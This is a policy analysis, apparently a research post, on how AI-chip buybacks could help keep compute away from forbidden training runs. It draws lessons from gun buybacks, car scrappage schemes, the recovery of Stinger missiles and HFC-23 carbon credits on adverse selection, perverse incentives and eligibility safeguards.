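Owners who declare a gun are only promising to hand it over. The gun-control group PolySeSouvient wrote in November that the number of guns collected was still unknown, and that owners in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws keep the programme out, still had about 8,600 declared guns (*Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu*, 2026). Elsewhere, few police forces volunteered to help. Gunn Reid reports in *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* that Quebec and four local partners agreed to take at most 12,836 guns, about a fifth of those declared outside the two provinces. Federal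 police and mobile teams were supposed to collect the rest.

The government has also extended the amnesty four times. It was first due to end in April 2022 and now runs until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban, probably in 2027, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). An owner who expects the challenge to succeed can therefore keep a banned gun for now without risking prosecution, but forgoes the compensation.

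| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 | Canada, individuals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 640,000 collected | 61,332 collected | 68,793 declared |
| Estimated share of banned guns | 40–80% | 26% to nearly all | 14–55% |
| Wait between ban and first payments | Months | Months | Nearly six years |
| Administration per dollar of compensation | 19 cents | 34 cents | About $2 (whole programme's budget) |

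Canada's administrative costs look so high partly because only C$249 million of its C$742 million budget is for compensation. The final ratio will depend on actual spending. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, again from a hostile outlet, cites federal records showing C$58.4 million for individuals, on top of about C$96 million for businesses.

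### Australia tries again

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them had a gun licence and six guns, according to *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*, in which Albanese and Burke announced what was to be the largest buyback since 1996. The federal government had paid for the whole 1996 buyback. This time it asked the states to share the cost, and the national plan stalled, according to AFP's *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined.

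New South Wales now lets most people own no more than four guns, or ten for farmers and sport shooters. The state's buyback opened on 2 November 2026 and pays up to A$1,000 for each gun. Infostart's *Gyökeresen átalakítják a fegyvertartást Ausztráliában az antiszemita lövöldözés nyomán* (2026) gives the examples of A$1,000 for a revolver and A$450 for an air rifle. A second phase in early 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns. The state's premier said owners could hand in hundreds of thousands of guns, and the authorities expect the rules to affect about 50,000 owners, according to UNN's *Australia to pay up to $6,000 for turning in weapons*.

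Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. Together these are just under 1 percent of the state's 1.16 million guns. One month is too short to judge the scheme, especially as owners of expensive guns have good reason to wait for the second phase. But its design has an obvious weakness, because the limit of four guns lets owners choose which ones to give up, whereas the 1996 law prohibited particular types. Most people will presumably part with their oldest and cheapest guns.

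### What a chip programme could copy

A chip programme could copy Australia's combination of a ban and a payment. Australian owners had a year to take the money, after which any gun they had kept was illegal and had no buyer. Voluntary buybacks in American cities can offer only the payment. Canada shows how a movable deadline weakens the threat of a ban, and this would matter more for chips because they earn money while their owners wait. At 2025–26 rental prices, a year's delay would bring in $18,000 to $23,000 per H100-equivalent before costs, which is more than the $17,000 needed to replace the chip.

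A published price list would also work for chips, and a few dozen models would cover most of the stock. But used guns hold their value fairly well, whereas a used chip may lose a third of its value each year. At that rate, a government that fixed its prices for twelve months, as Australia did, would be paying one and a half times the market price by the last day. Owners would have a strong reason to keep using their chips until then. Lowering the price by about 3 percent a month would remove the incentive to wait. The list should also cover damaged boards, bare processors and other parts from the start, or governments may have the same kind of problem Australia had with the five tonnes of machine-gun parts.

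The best lesson from the Capital Territory is to register the hardware before offering to buy it. Chipmakers' sales records would give a much better starting point than most gun programmes had, at least for large owners, but they would be less useful for second-hand chips and small clusters supplied through resellers. Customs records could fill some of the gaps if officials first reconcile them with the sales records, which New Zealand's police apparently never did for guns.

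Australia had advantages that a chip programme would lack. It has no land borders, and almost no domestic factories sold guns to the public, so an import ban cut off the supply. Reuter and Mouzos also put annual imports in the decade to 1997 at only 1 to 2 percent of the stock, and the buyback removed more guns than the country had imported in those ten years. By contrast, the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the last year.

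A chip programme would benefit more from the passage of time than Australia's gun buyback did. A gun hidden in 1996 probably still fires today, but a chip in use lasts only a few years and needs power and cooling whenever it runs. If chip production stopped, hidden chips would gradually wear out, although better software would let the remaining ones do more.

The Capital Territory's 96 percent compliance would be an excellent result for guns, but it might not be enough for chips. If 3.8 percent of the world's 33 million H100-equivalents stayed in private hands, the remaining 1.25 million would be enough for about 600 clusters of 2,000 H100s. If the five largest owners surrendered everything and the rest complied at the territory's rate, there would still be enough for about 180 such clusters. But unlike a murderer, who needs only one gun, somebody who wanted to train a dangerous model would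 have to gather thousands of these chips or link them together, which would give investigators a chance to notice.

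## Would a voluntary programme reach the owners who matter?

Australian gun owners who refused the buyback and kept a banned gun were breaking the law. A government without the votes for a similar law on AI chips could still offer to buy them from anyone willing to sell. The main problem would be adverse selection, because a voluntary offer tends to attract mostly the owners whose hardware matters least.

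### Why the wrong owners sell

The idea comes from Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which considered used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. Because buyers can't tell good cars from faulty ones ("lemons"), both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and may not sell, so Akerlof concluded that most cars traded would be lemons.

A government buying chips can easily tell an H100 from an A100, but it can't see what the owner plans to do with it. Owners will sell if the price offered is higher than the chip's value to them, so if everyone gets the same offer, the programme collects the least valued chips first. An owner who wants to train a forbidden model probably values the hardware unusually highly, so they would be among the last to sell.

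Consider three owners, with invented valuations:

- A university has 200 retired A100s, equal to about 64 H100s. Nobody there uses them, so it values them at $2,000 each.
- A small cloud company rents out 100 H100s and expects each to earn another $18,000 after costs.
- A group planning a secret training run also has 100 H100s. It expects the model to be worth $50 million, or $500,000 per chip, and it can't buy replacements because production has stopped.

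| Price per chip | Who sells | Cost | Share of computing power collected | Time the group needs for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | University | $600,000 | 24% | 117 days |
| $20,000 | University and cloud company | $6 million | 62% | 117 days |
| Just over $500,000 | All three | $200 million | 100% | It has no chips |

Suppose the chance of a forbidden run is 0.1 percent at the university, 1 percent at the cloud company and 90 percent at the group. The expected number of forbidden runs is then 0.911. Paying $20,000 per chip collects 62 percent of the computing power but reduces the expected number of runs by only 0.011, or about 1 percent. Different numbers would change the size of the gap between the share of computing power collected and the share of risk removed, but the gap will be large whenever the most dangerous owner refuses to sell.

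If new chips were still on sale, the group would not hold out for $500,000. It could sell its H100s and replace them, which would delay the secret run only until the new ones arrived.

### What American cities bought

American cities have run voluntary gun buybacks since 1974, when Baltimore paid $50 for each gun and asked no questions. It collected about 13,500, but homicides and gun assaults then rose by more than half. Crime in one city can rise for many reasons, so *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) studied many cities together. It found 339 buybacks between 1991 and 2015 and based its main estimates on 94 of them, in 43 cities with suitable crime records. It compared the change in gun crime after a buyback with the change over the same months in cities that hadn't held one, adjusting for differences in population, income, gun laws and policing.

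The journal version, *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?* (2025), found no fall in gun crime after buybacks and ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a fall of more than 1.2 percent in the following year. It also found no reduction in gun homicides or suicides. Gun crime seemed to rise by about 7 percent in the first two months, but a more cautious statistical test suggested that this could be chance.

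These results are weaker evidence of adverse selection than they seem, because the programmes were so small. The median buyback collected 157 guns. Americans own about 1.2 guns per person, so a city of 100,000 people would have around 120,000 guns, and a typical buyback would remove 0.13 percent of them. Even if those guns were as dangerous as the average, the effect on crime would be far too small for the study to detect. *Gun buy back programs probably don't work* (Wheeler 2022) estimates that city programmes would have to be about twenty times larger for their effect to stand out from normal variation in crime.

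Surveys of the sellers are better evidence. Research cited by Ferrazares and colleagues found that sellers were mostly white men over 55 with above-average incomes, who typically lived outside the city. More than half still had another gun at home. About a quarter said the gun they sold wasn't in good working order, and over half of the guns were inheritances or gifts. Cities paid between $25 and $450, while even a used gun could easily cost more than $500, so people with good guns had little reason to sell. A research review quoted by The Journalist's Resource found a possible small reduction in suicides among older white men but no effect on homicides, which is roughly what one would expect if these men were the main sellers.

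Boston tried harder to reach the right guns in 2006. It paid $200 per gun, put its collection points in high-crime areas and asked for proof that sellers lived in the city. All 1,019 guns it collected were handguns, which suggests that the design of an offer can influence what people bring in. Shootings fell by 30 percent over the next four years, but the buyback was only one part of a wider campaign against violence, so it may not have caused the fall.

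### Cars with little life left

Studies of car-scrapping schemes measure adverse selection more directly, by estimating how long a scrapped car would otherwise have stayed on the road. In 1992 a power company in Delaware offered $500 for cars built before 1980 and bought 125 of them. Researchers asked both owners who accepted and owners who refused how long they expected to keep the car and what price they would have taken. Resources' *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality?* gives the results, and the last column is calculated from them.

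| Offer | Share of old cars sold | Years those cars had left | Share of all remaining car-years removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.3% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| $700 (estimate) | 13% | 2.1 | 6.5% |
| Average old car | – | 4.2 | – |

Assuming that the scrapped cars were average would have overstated the benefit by a factor of two and a half. The table also shows that raising the offer by 40 percent would have removed nearly four times as many car-years, at about $330 each instead of $290. *Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1996) used the Delaware data to estimate how much pollution each possible price would prevent. Nobody has surveyed chip owners in this way, but a government could do so cheaply before setting a price.

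Evidence from California is more mixed. Jennifer Dill's *Scrapping Old Cars*, in Access Magazine, reports on her survey of more than 1,200 people who had sold cars to a San Francisco Bay Area programme for $500. A quarter would otherwise have junked the car or given it to charity. About three-quarters of the cars might have stayed on the road for around three more years, so most of the money did retire cars early. But owners of the most heavily used old cars didn't take part, perhaps because they couldn't afford another. *Clunkers or Junkers?* (Sandler, 2012) used emissions-inspection records instead of owners' answers to evaluate a long-running Californian programme, and found that adverse selection remained a problem throughout.

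The largest American scheme, Cash for Clunkers, paid $3,500 to $4,500 to people who replaced an old car with a more efficient new one in the summer of 2009. A review by Woody (2024) puts the number of cars replaced at 680,000. Economists disagree about how many of those purchases would have happened in the same two months anyway:

- Green, Melzer and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerator or Brake?*, compared households whose cars qualified with households whose similar cars didn't. They credit the scheme with about 500,000 purchases, so about a quarter would have happened anyway.
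- Li, Linn and Spiller (2012), in *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"*, used Canada as a comparison and put the share of wasted spending at about 45 percent.
- Hoekstra, Puller and West (2014), in *Cash for Corollas*, compared households just on either side of the eligibility limit and arrived at nearly 60 percent.

Most of the extra car purchases under the 2009 US Cash for Clunkers programme were made early. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2012) found that lower sales over the next ten months cancelled out most of the increase. A chip buyback could similarly waste money by paying cloud companies for A100s they were about to replace.

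Adverse selection would probably be a bigger problem for chip buybacks than for car scrapping schemes. Worn-out cars are worth little and pollute more per mile, so scrapping schemes attract some of the cars that most need to be removed. In Delaware, cars that had repeatedly failed the emissions test emitted about 60 percent more hydrocarbons than the others, and their owners were slightly more willing to sell. The fastest AI chips are the most useful for a forbidden run and also the most valuable, so a buyback would probably attract slower chips first.

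### How Scher and colleagues rate compensation

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, compensation supports a legal duty to declare chips. It is one of eleven tools for finding and moving chips. They rate each tool for different cluster sizes, once for a government searching its own territory and once for foreign governments checking the result. The table shows five of the tools.

| Tool | Domestic, 10,000 or more | Domestic, 1,000 | Domestic, 16 to 100 | International, best rating at any size |
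|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and storage | No rating | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | No rating | No rating | Very useful | No rating |
| Black-market monitoring | No rating | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

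Large clusters get no rating for compensation, presumably because authorities can find them without it. The buildings are visible in satellite images, and the owners are well-known companies. For clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, even sales records and inspections are only somewhat useful to domestic authorities, so a tool that encourages owners to come forward voluntarily is worth more.

The international rating is low for a different reason. A payment gives a company some incentive to declare its chips, but a government hiding chips from a rival won't reveal them for money. Its rivals would learn a little from the list of chips that private owners had sold, but nothing about a secret state project.

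Scher and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgment, not on a trial. "Very useful" seems right for small clusters whose owners are honest but busy, or unsure of the rules. It is too generous for owners who are hiding their chips on purpose, and the ratings don't separate the two groups.

### Making a better offer

A government could reduce the waste by pricing chips according to performance. *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively* (Linn, 2020) modelled the American car fleet and found that paying $500 for any car over ten years old would cost about $610 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Tying the payment to each car's expected future emissions, estimated from its model, age and mileage, would cut the cost to about $300. In the example of the three owners, paying $20,000 per H100-equivalent rather than per chip would bring in the same chips for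 $3.3 million instead of $6 million, because the university would get only $6,400 for each A100.

Pricing chips by performance would save money without changing who sells. The cloud company and the secret group own the same model of chip, so they would get the same offer. No measurement of a chip shows what its owner will train next year, whereas a car's mileage gives some idea of how much driving it has left.

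Car schemes also try to turn away vehicles that would soon be scrapped anyway. The Bay Area programme accepted only cars that still ran, and a memo from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) recommends an age limit or mileage cap. Excluding retired chips in the same way would be a mistake, because a retired A100 still works and its owner may sell it to anyone, whereas a car about to be scrapped will soon stop polluting. Scher and colleagues propose buying even broken chips, at a reduced price, so that nobody could repair them and use them without monitoring.

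Paying owners to move their chips into monitored buildings would reach more of the useful hardware, because owners would keep the chips and the income. Scher and colleagues suggest cheap electricity as an inducement. An H100 running all year at its full 700 watts uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs $610 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Free power for the cloud company's 100 chips would cost about $61,000 a year, while buying them would cost $2 million. The secret group would still refuse, since inspectors would see what it was doing. Some honest owners would also refuse because they handle confidential data or need their machines nearby, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of bad intent.

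### Amnesties, informants and deadlines

Some owners may want to sell but fear prosecution. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and many of these have presumably passed through dealers who care only about profit. An amnesty would let such dealers sell to the government as safely as to anyone else. It should work better on people who hold chips to resell than on people who want to use them. However, an American promise not to prosecute means little to a Chinese company that American courts could never reach.

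Baltimore's promise to ask no questions is the simplest kind of amnesty, but if sellers are anonymous, investigators can't learn who supplied the chips or whether the sellers have more. A government could instead offer immunity only to sellers who give this information. It would collect fewer chips but get more leads, which is probably worthwhile when the aim is to find hidden clusters.

Rewards for informants avoid the main problem with a buyback because the money goes to someone other than the owner. The secret group may value its chips at $500,000 each, but the technician who repairs its cooling system doesn't share that stake. A reward of $1 million for revealing 100 hidden H100s is $10,000 per chip, less than the estimated second-hand price, and the government pays only if inspectors find the chips.

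How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. If n people know it and each independently has a chance q of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one reports it in that year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 10% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost certain |

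The formula is too optimistic for a group that chooses its members for loyalty, because their decisions are not independent. Scher and colleagues expect even a carefully compartmentalised state project to involve many people, which is why they rate whistleblowers more highly for international checks than for domestic ones. They would appeal to potential whistleblowers' patriotism and concern for humanity, and don't discuss cash. A reward might persuade people whom these appeals don't move, but it would also attract false reports. Someone inside a state project would also need a safe way out of the country before any sum seemed worth the risk.

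Undercover officers could also pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Scher and colleagues think these stings would work well against small private clusters but would cause disputes over sovereignty if one country ran them in another. A buyback might make stings easier by drawing honest sellers away from the black market, so that a larger share of the remaining traders had something to hide.

Another option is to make the offer voluntary at first and announce a ban from a fixed date, as Australia did with guns. If the cloud company expects to earn $18,000 per chip spread evenly over three years, and the ban takes effect in six months, it can earn only $3,000 per chip before the ban. An offer of $5,000 would be enough. The ban would lower the group's valuation much less. Even if the group expects a one-in-five chance of losing its chips before the run is finished, each chip is still worth $400,000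 to it, before accounting for the risk of prison.

A deadline therefore makes it cheaper to collect chips from honest owners, but doesn't persuade dangerous owners to sell. It helps against dangerous owners once it has passed, because police can then seize any undeclared chip without having to prove what it was for. Police don't get that power from a voluntary programme that isn't backed by a ban.

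### Why collecting harmless chips might still help

A programme that buys only from harmless owners can still make a secret run harder, because those owners sell their old chips and a secret group could buy them. In the example, the group needs 117 days to reach 10²⁴ operations with its own 100 H100s. If it also bought the university's and the cloud company's chips, it would have 264 H100-equivalents and need only 44 days, assuming it could make the mixed hardware work together efficiently. If the programme bought those chips first, the group couldn't get them. Supporters of gun buybacks similarly argue that criminals can't steal a gun that a law-abiding owner has already sold to the programme. The city programmes were too small to test this argument.

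A large enough programme would also raise the price of the remaining used chips. The Delaware researchers saw this as a drawback of car scrapping, because the programme would have to pay more for each later car. For chips, it would be partly an advantage because a secret buyer would also have to pay more, though the higher price could bring more used chips onto the market. Both effects would be small while factories were still selling new chips in large numbers.

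A voluntary programme would also leave inspectors with fewer clusters to search. Suppose sales records point to 10,000 small undeclared clusters, ten of which belong to people planning forbidden runs, and inspectors can visit 500 a year. If they choose at random, they will find one dangerous cluster every two years on average. If nine-tenths of the harmless owners sell their chips, about 1,000 clusters remain, and the same inspectors will find about five dangerous ones in the first year. This works only for clusters that appear in the records, so the programme would not make it easier to find a group that bought smuggled chips for cash.

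Registering chips would shorten the inspectors' list just as well as buying them, at no purchase cost to the government. The cloud company could declare its H100s and keep renting them out. Buying the university's A100s would be a better use of the money, because nobody is using them and registering them would mean tracking them through every later sale. The government could buy and destroy all 200 at $3,000 each for $600,000, about a tenth of what it would spend if it offered $20,000 for every chip.

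## Could a buyback price cause more chips to be smuggled or made?

When a government publishes a price for AI chips, people who own none can also respond to it. A manufacturer could make chips just to hand them in, and a smuggler could bring them in from abroad. Owners could spend the payment on newer chips, and companies that expect a buyback in a few years could buy more hardware now. Each of these responses is profitable under different conditions.

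| Response | When it pays | Effect on the world's usable chips |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips to hand in | The payment exceeds the cost of manufacture, and no customer offers more | No reduction |
| Importing chips to hand in | The payment exceeds the foreign price plus the cost and risk of smuggling, and no local buyer offers more | A reduction, until factories replace the chips abroad |
| Spending the payment on newer chips | New chips are on sale and still earn more than they cost | A smaller reduction, or even an increase |
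| Buying early | Income from the chip plus the likely payment exceeds its price | An increase before the programme begins |

Importing chips to sell in a buyback wastes the buying country's money but removes hardware from the country that exported them. Buying chips early, in anticipation of a buyback, is probably the most dangerous response, because the extra chips are used in the meantime and stay in use if the buyback never happens.

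### What an H100 costs to make

The usual figure for Nvidia's cost per H100 is $3,320. This is an estimate by the investment bank Raymond James, which Barron's writer Tae Kim posted online in August 2023. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023) warns that it may cover only the bare manufacturing cost, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* says it is unclear how detailed the analysis was.

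Two other estimates suggest that the figure is roughly right. SemiAnalysis' *AI Server Cost Analysis* puts Nvidia's price for a server with eight H100s at about $270,000 and its gross profit at almost $190,000. That leaves a cost of about $10,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. For the newer B200, Epoch AI's estimate is $6,400, as reported by IntuitionLabs. It covers the processor, memory, packaging and defective parts, but not research and development. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so this is about $2,800 per H100-equivalent.

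While customers pay $25,000 for an H100, nobody will hand one in for $17,000, the estimated cost of replacing its computing power. That would change if a government banned private use and became the only legal buyer. Nvidia could then make an H100 for $3,320, hand it in for $17,000 and keep $13,680. If chipmakers kept making about 20 million H100-equivalents a year, as they did in the year to mid-2026, the government would owe them $340 billion a year for chips that had cost perhaps $66 billion to make.

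Obsolescence can have the same effect without a ban. Suppose a government fixes its offer in 2026 at $11,000, the estimated second-hand price of an H100, and the market price then falls by a third each year. By 2028 a used H100 would sell for $4,900, and a manufacturer with idle machinery could profit by making more to sell to the government. But manufacturers would prefer to make newer chips as long as customers wanted them.

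Chips made for redemption wouldn't have to be useful. Memory is about half the cost of a B200, according to IntuitionLabs. If the government paid by arithmetic speed alone, a manufacturer could leave out most of the memory and be paid the same for a chip nearly useless for training. A price list of named models would prevent this. Manufacturing rejects are another risk. Scher and colleagues would pay a reduced price for broken chips, and factories already have defective processors to throw away. The programme should therefore exclude chips that no customer ever bought in working order.

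Very few companies can make advanced chips, so this kind of fraud is much easier to police than making guns at home. Officials would mainly have to watch a handful of large factories and the firms that supply memory for the chips.

A more ordinary problem is that owners may spend the payment on new chips. Even at $11,000 per H100-equivalent, they can replace about 65 percent of the computing power they gave up. A flat price per chip can make this worse, since $20,000 for an old A100 would buy new hardware 3.7 times as fast as the chip it replaced.

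### Chips go where the price is highest

China's black market shows how much chip prices can differ between countries. In April 2026 a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) there, against a list price of around $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* relays Financial Times figures that show a wider gap, with an American price of about $400,000. A standard B300 server has eight chips, equal to 20 H100s, so these prices amount to $50,000–$55,000 per H100-equivalent in China and $20,000–$27,500 in the United States.

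An American buyback at $17,000 would therefore attract no chips from China. The greater danger is that owners would smuggle chips out of the United States. At that rate, the government would pay $340,000 for a B300 server. If a ban prevented the owner from using or selling the server at home, smuggling it to China could bring in $660,000 more, before smuggling costs. Owners of older servers could also be tempted. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with five-year-old A100s have tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. The American programme would pay about $44,000 for such a server if it holds eight chips.

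If the government raised its offer to match the Chinese price of $55,000 per H100-equivalent, anyone could buy new B300 servers for half that or less per H100-equivalent and hand them straight in. While chips sell for so much more in China, no single price can keep American chips in the country without also attracting new ones, so the government needs rules about which chips qualify.

The CIA faced a similar problem when it tried to recover Stinger missiles, portable anti-aircraft weapons that the United States had given to Afghan rebels in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) reports that the rebels received about 1,000 and used up to 250. The missiles originally cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, but by 1993 they were selling for more than $100,000 on the black market. The CIA's first $10 million would have bought over 300 missiles at the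 original price, but only 100 at $100,000 each. Other buyers outbid American agents, and the CIA asked for another $55 million.

The price continued to rise. Dawn's *26 Stingers retrieved, 200 still missing*, citing someone involved in the deals, says that the United States paid $65,000 per missile in the early 1990s and $120,000 after the attacks of September 2001. Owners who had refused the early offers did well by waiting. Nobody seems to have made Stingers to sell to the CIA, which is unsurprising because the United States controlled their manufacture. But several other countries made or were developing similar missiles, so buying every Stinger would not have kept such weapons from terrorists. A chip programme that left out foreign designs would likewise leave similar chips available.

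A buyback on China's black market would probably also raise prices. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the rise in the server's price there to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. A government that bought the same scarce servers would add to demand, and the higher price would give the remaining smugglers more reason to take risks.

### Waste gas worth more than the product

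Carbon credits provide better evidence that people will produce something harmful to be paid for destroying it. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions they prevented, or the equivalent in other gases. They sold the credits to richer countries, which counted them towards their emissions targets.

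Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, sets out the economics:

- Making one kilogram of HCFC-22 also produced about 0.03 kilograms of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide.
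- Destroying that much HFC-23 earned 0.351 credits, worth €3.51 at €10 each.
- The destruction cost about €0.09.
- The kilogram of HCFC-22 sold for about €1.60.

A plant could therefore earn more than twice as much from its waste as from its product. To discourage plants from making gas just to destroy it, the mechanism's board paid only for existing production capacity at plants with at least three years of records from 2000 to 2004. It also capped the waste that a plant could count at 3 percent of its HCFC-22 output.

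Wara found signs that plants had adjusted to these rules. DuPont had kept its waste as low as 1.3 percent in the United States, but the 19 participating plants reported an average of 2.99 percent, almost exactly the maximum. Their output had also grown by 50 percent in the years that set their limits, rather than the 33 percent analysts had expected. The plants may have been meeting demand for refrigerant, and Wara says the public data can't settle the question. Schneider (2011) provides stronger evidence in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it.

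The scheme may not have issued too many credits overall. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some plants received too many credits and others too few, so the two errors may have cancelled out. But the price was far too high. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while rich countries would probably pay €250 million to €750 million for it.

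Russia had weaker oversight and worse results. Under a parallel scheme for industrialised countries, the host government could approve projects and issue credits itself. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports on research into four Russian plants that had earned 54 million credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, SF6. One plant's rate of waste SF6 generation rose from a historical 2 percent to 16.9 percent. Three plants had dropped the safeguards in their project plans, and the fourth never had any. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the three plants dropped their safeguards in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

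A chip buyback paid for by several countries would be open to the same abuse if each government certified its own chips. A government whose companies received foreign money for every certified chip would have little reason to reject doubtful ones. Inspectors from the paying countries would have to check the records themselves.

### Printed guns, rat tails and cobras

In August 2022 New York's Attorney General held a gun buyback in Utica. People handed in 296 guns, including 177 "ghost guns" (homemade guns without serial numbers), according to her office's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2022). A man who called himself Kem later claimed that he had 3D-printed a batch of gun parts, driven six hours to the event and left with 42 gift cards worth $500 each, according to The Washington Times (2022). *Man Gets $21,000 for 3D Printed Guns in NY* reports that he handed in more than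 110 items. If that is right, he supplied over 60 percent of the official ghost gun total. The same article describes a man in Houston who received more than $3,000 for 62 printed guns.

New York had changed its prices by the following April. 94.3 Lite FM's *9 New York Locations Holding Gun Buybacks in April* lists $25 for a 3D-printed or other homemade gun, so Kem's 110 items would have brought him $2,750. The state paid $500 for the first handgun a person brought and $150 for each later one. But it still paid $500 for a ghost gun, so staff had to decide whether a homemade gun counted as a ghost gun. It also set no limit on the number of guns per person, according to Hornell Sun's *NYS Attorney General announces first ever, statewide "gun-buyback" on April 29*.

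Discussions of this problem often cite two older stories about people breeding animals to collect bounties. The one about rats in Hanoi is well documented. The historian Michael Vann found French colonial records of a bounty on rat tails in 1902, after which officials saw live rats without tails and learned that people were breeding them. The story that Indians bred cobras for a British bounty in Delhi has much weaker evidence. The German economist Horst Siebert made it famous in a 2001 book, but nobody seems to have produced a record from the time that confirms it.

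A buyback that paid for circuit boards or coolers would let owners keep the processors, just as Hanoi's payments for rat tails let people keep the rats. A buyback should pay the full price only for a complete chip with its processor and memory, and any payment for loose parts should be small.

### Buying now for a later buyback

If owners expect a buyback, the stock can increase before it starts. Governments buy back fishing boats, for example, to reduce overfishing. In 2005, Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila used a mathematical model to argue that owners who expect a buyback will invest in more boats than they otherwise would, because they can count on getting some of the money back. The buyback may then remove few boats beyond those it encouraged people to buy. The model doesn't show how often this happens, but the reasoning applies directly to chips.

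Suppose a chip costs N, its owner expects it to earn E after running costs, and there is a chance q of a later buyback at price P. Leaving aside interest and the chip's other resale value, buying it pays when:

E + qP > N

If an H100-equivalent costs $17,000 and will earn $15,000, a company won't buy it. A 50 percent chance of a $10,000 buyback adds $5,000 to the expected return, which makes the chip worth buying. Lenders might also offer larger loans against chips if they expect the government to buy them later. Even public discussion of a generous programme could therefore increase demand slightly. But when AI companies are already buying all the chips they can get, the extra orders would mostly raise prices.

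### Which safeguards would work?

| Safeguard | What it needs | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off by date of manufacture | Makers' serial-number records | HFC-23 rules based on existing capacity |
| Proof of earlier ownership | Invoices, customs records or a register | Boston's 2006 gun buyback, which asked only for proof of residence |
| Price that falls over time | A believable promise not to raise it | None here; the Stinger price rose |
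| Quota or lower price for additional items | Checks on sellers' identities | New York's lower price for a second handgun |
| Common price across borders | Agreement among governments | Australia's single price list for all its states |
| Production limit | Inspection of factories | Russia's halt to weapons-uranium production before the American purchase |

The most useful eligibility rule is a cut-off by date of manufacture, because it removes the reward for making new chips to hand in, or for buying newly made ones in the hope of a later payment. The date should come before governments begin discussing the programme publicly. The HFC-23 rules used production records from as late as 2004, but the first projects entered the approval process in December 2003, and plants could have anticipated the scheme much earlier. Chip owners would find a cut-off harder to manipulate if collectors can confirm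 serial numbers, because a chip's date of manufacture is fixed.

Owners of chips made after the cut-off would not be paid to surrender them, so a ban or a duty to register would have to cover those chips. The HFC-23 rules left a similar gap. New refrigerant plants didn't qualify for credits, so nobody paid them to destroy their waste gas, and Wara expected them to keep releasing it.

Requiring proof that sellers owned their chips before the announcement would exclude people who bought old chips abroad just to sell them to the government. But it would also exclude most holders of smuggled chips, who have no genuine paperwork and whose chips governments especially want to find. A government could compromise by paying the full price to sellers with proof and a lower price to those without it. If equivalent chips cost $20,000 abroad, an offer of $11,000 without proof gives nobody a reason to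 import them. That offer would attract some dealers with stock they can't sell, but not those who could still sell in China for several times as much.

Quotas would help only a little. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a quota low enough to limit them would leave most of the stock in use. A quota on small sellers might stop someone like Kem, but he could get around it by bringing friends unless officials also checked where the goods came from. Lower prices for additional chips have the same weakness, and they also discourage honest owners from surrendering whole clusters.

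A falling price would discourage owners from waiting, but only if the government kept to its schedule. If few owners come forward, officials will want to raise the offer, as the CIA did for Stingers, and owners who expect this will wait. China reduced excessive payments in another way, by taxing income from HFC-23 credits at 65 percent. At €10 per credit, the tax made it unprofitable to produce the gas solely for the credits, but Wara calculated that this would become profitable again above about €15. A fixed deduction may therefore fail if market prices change.

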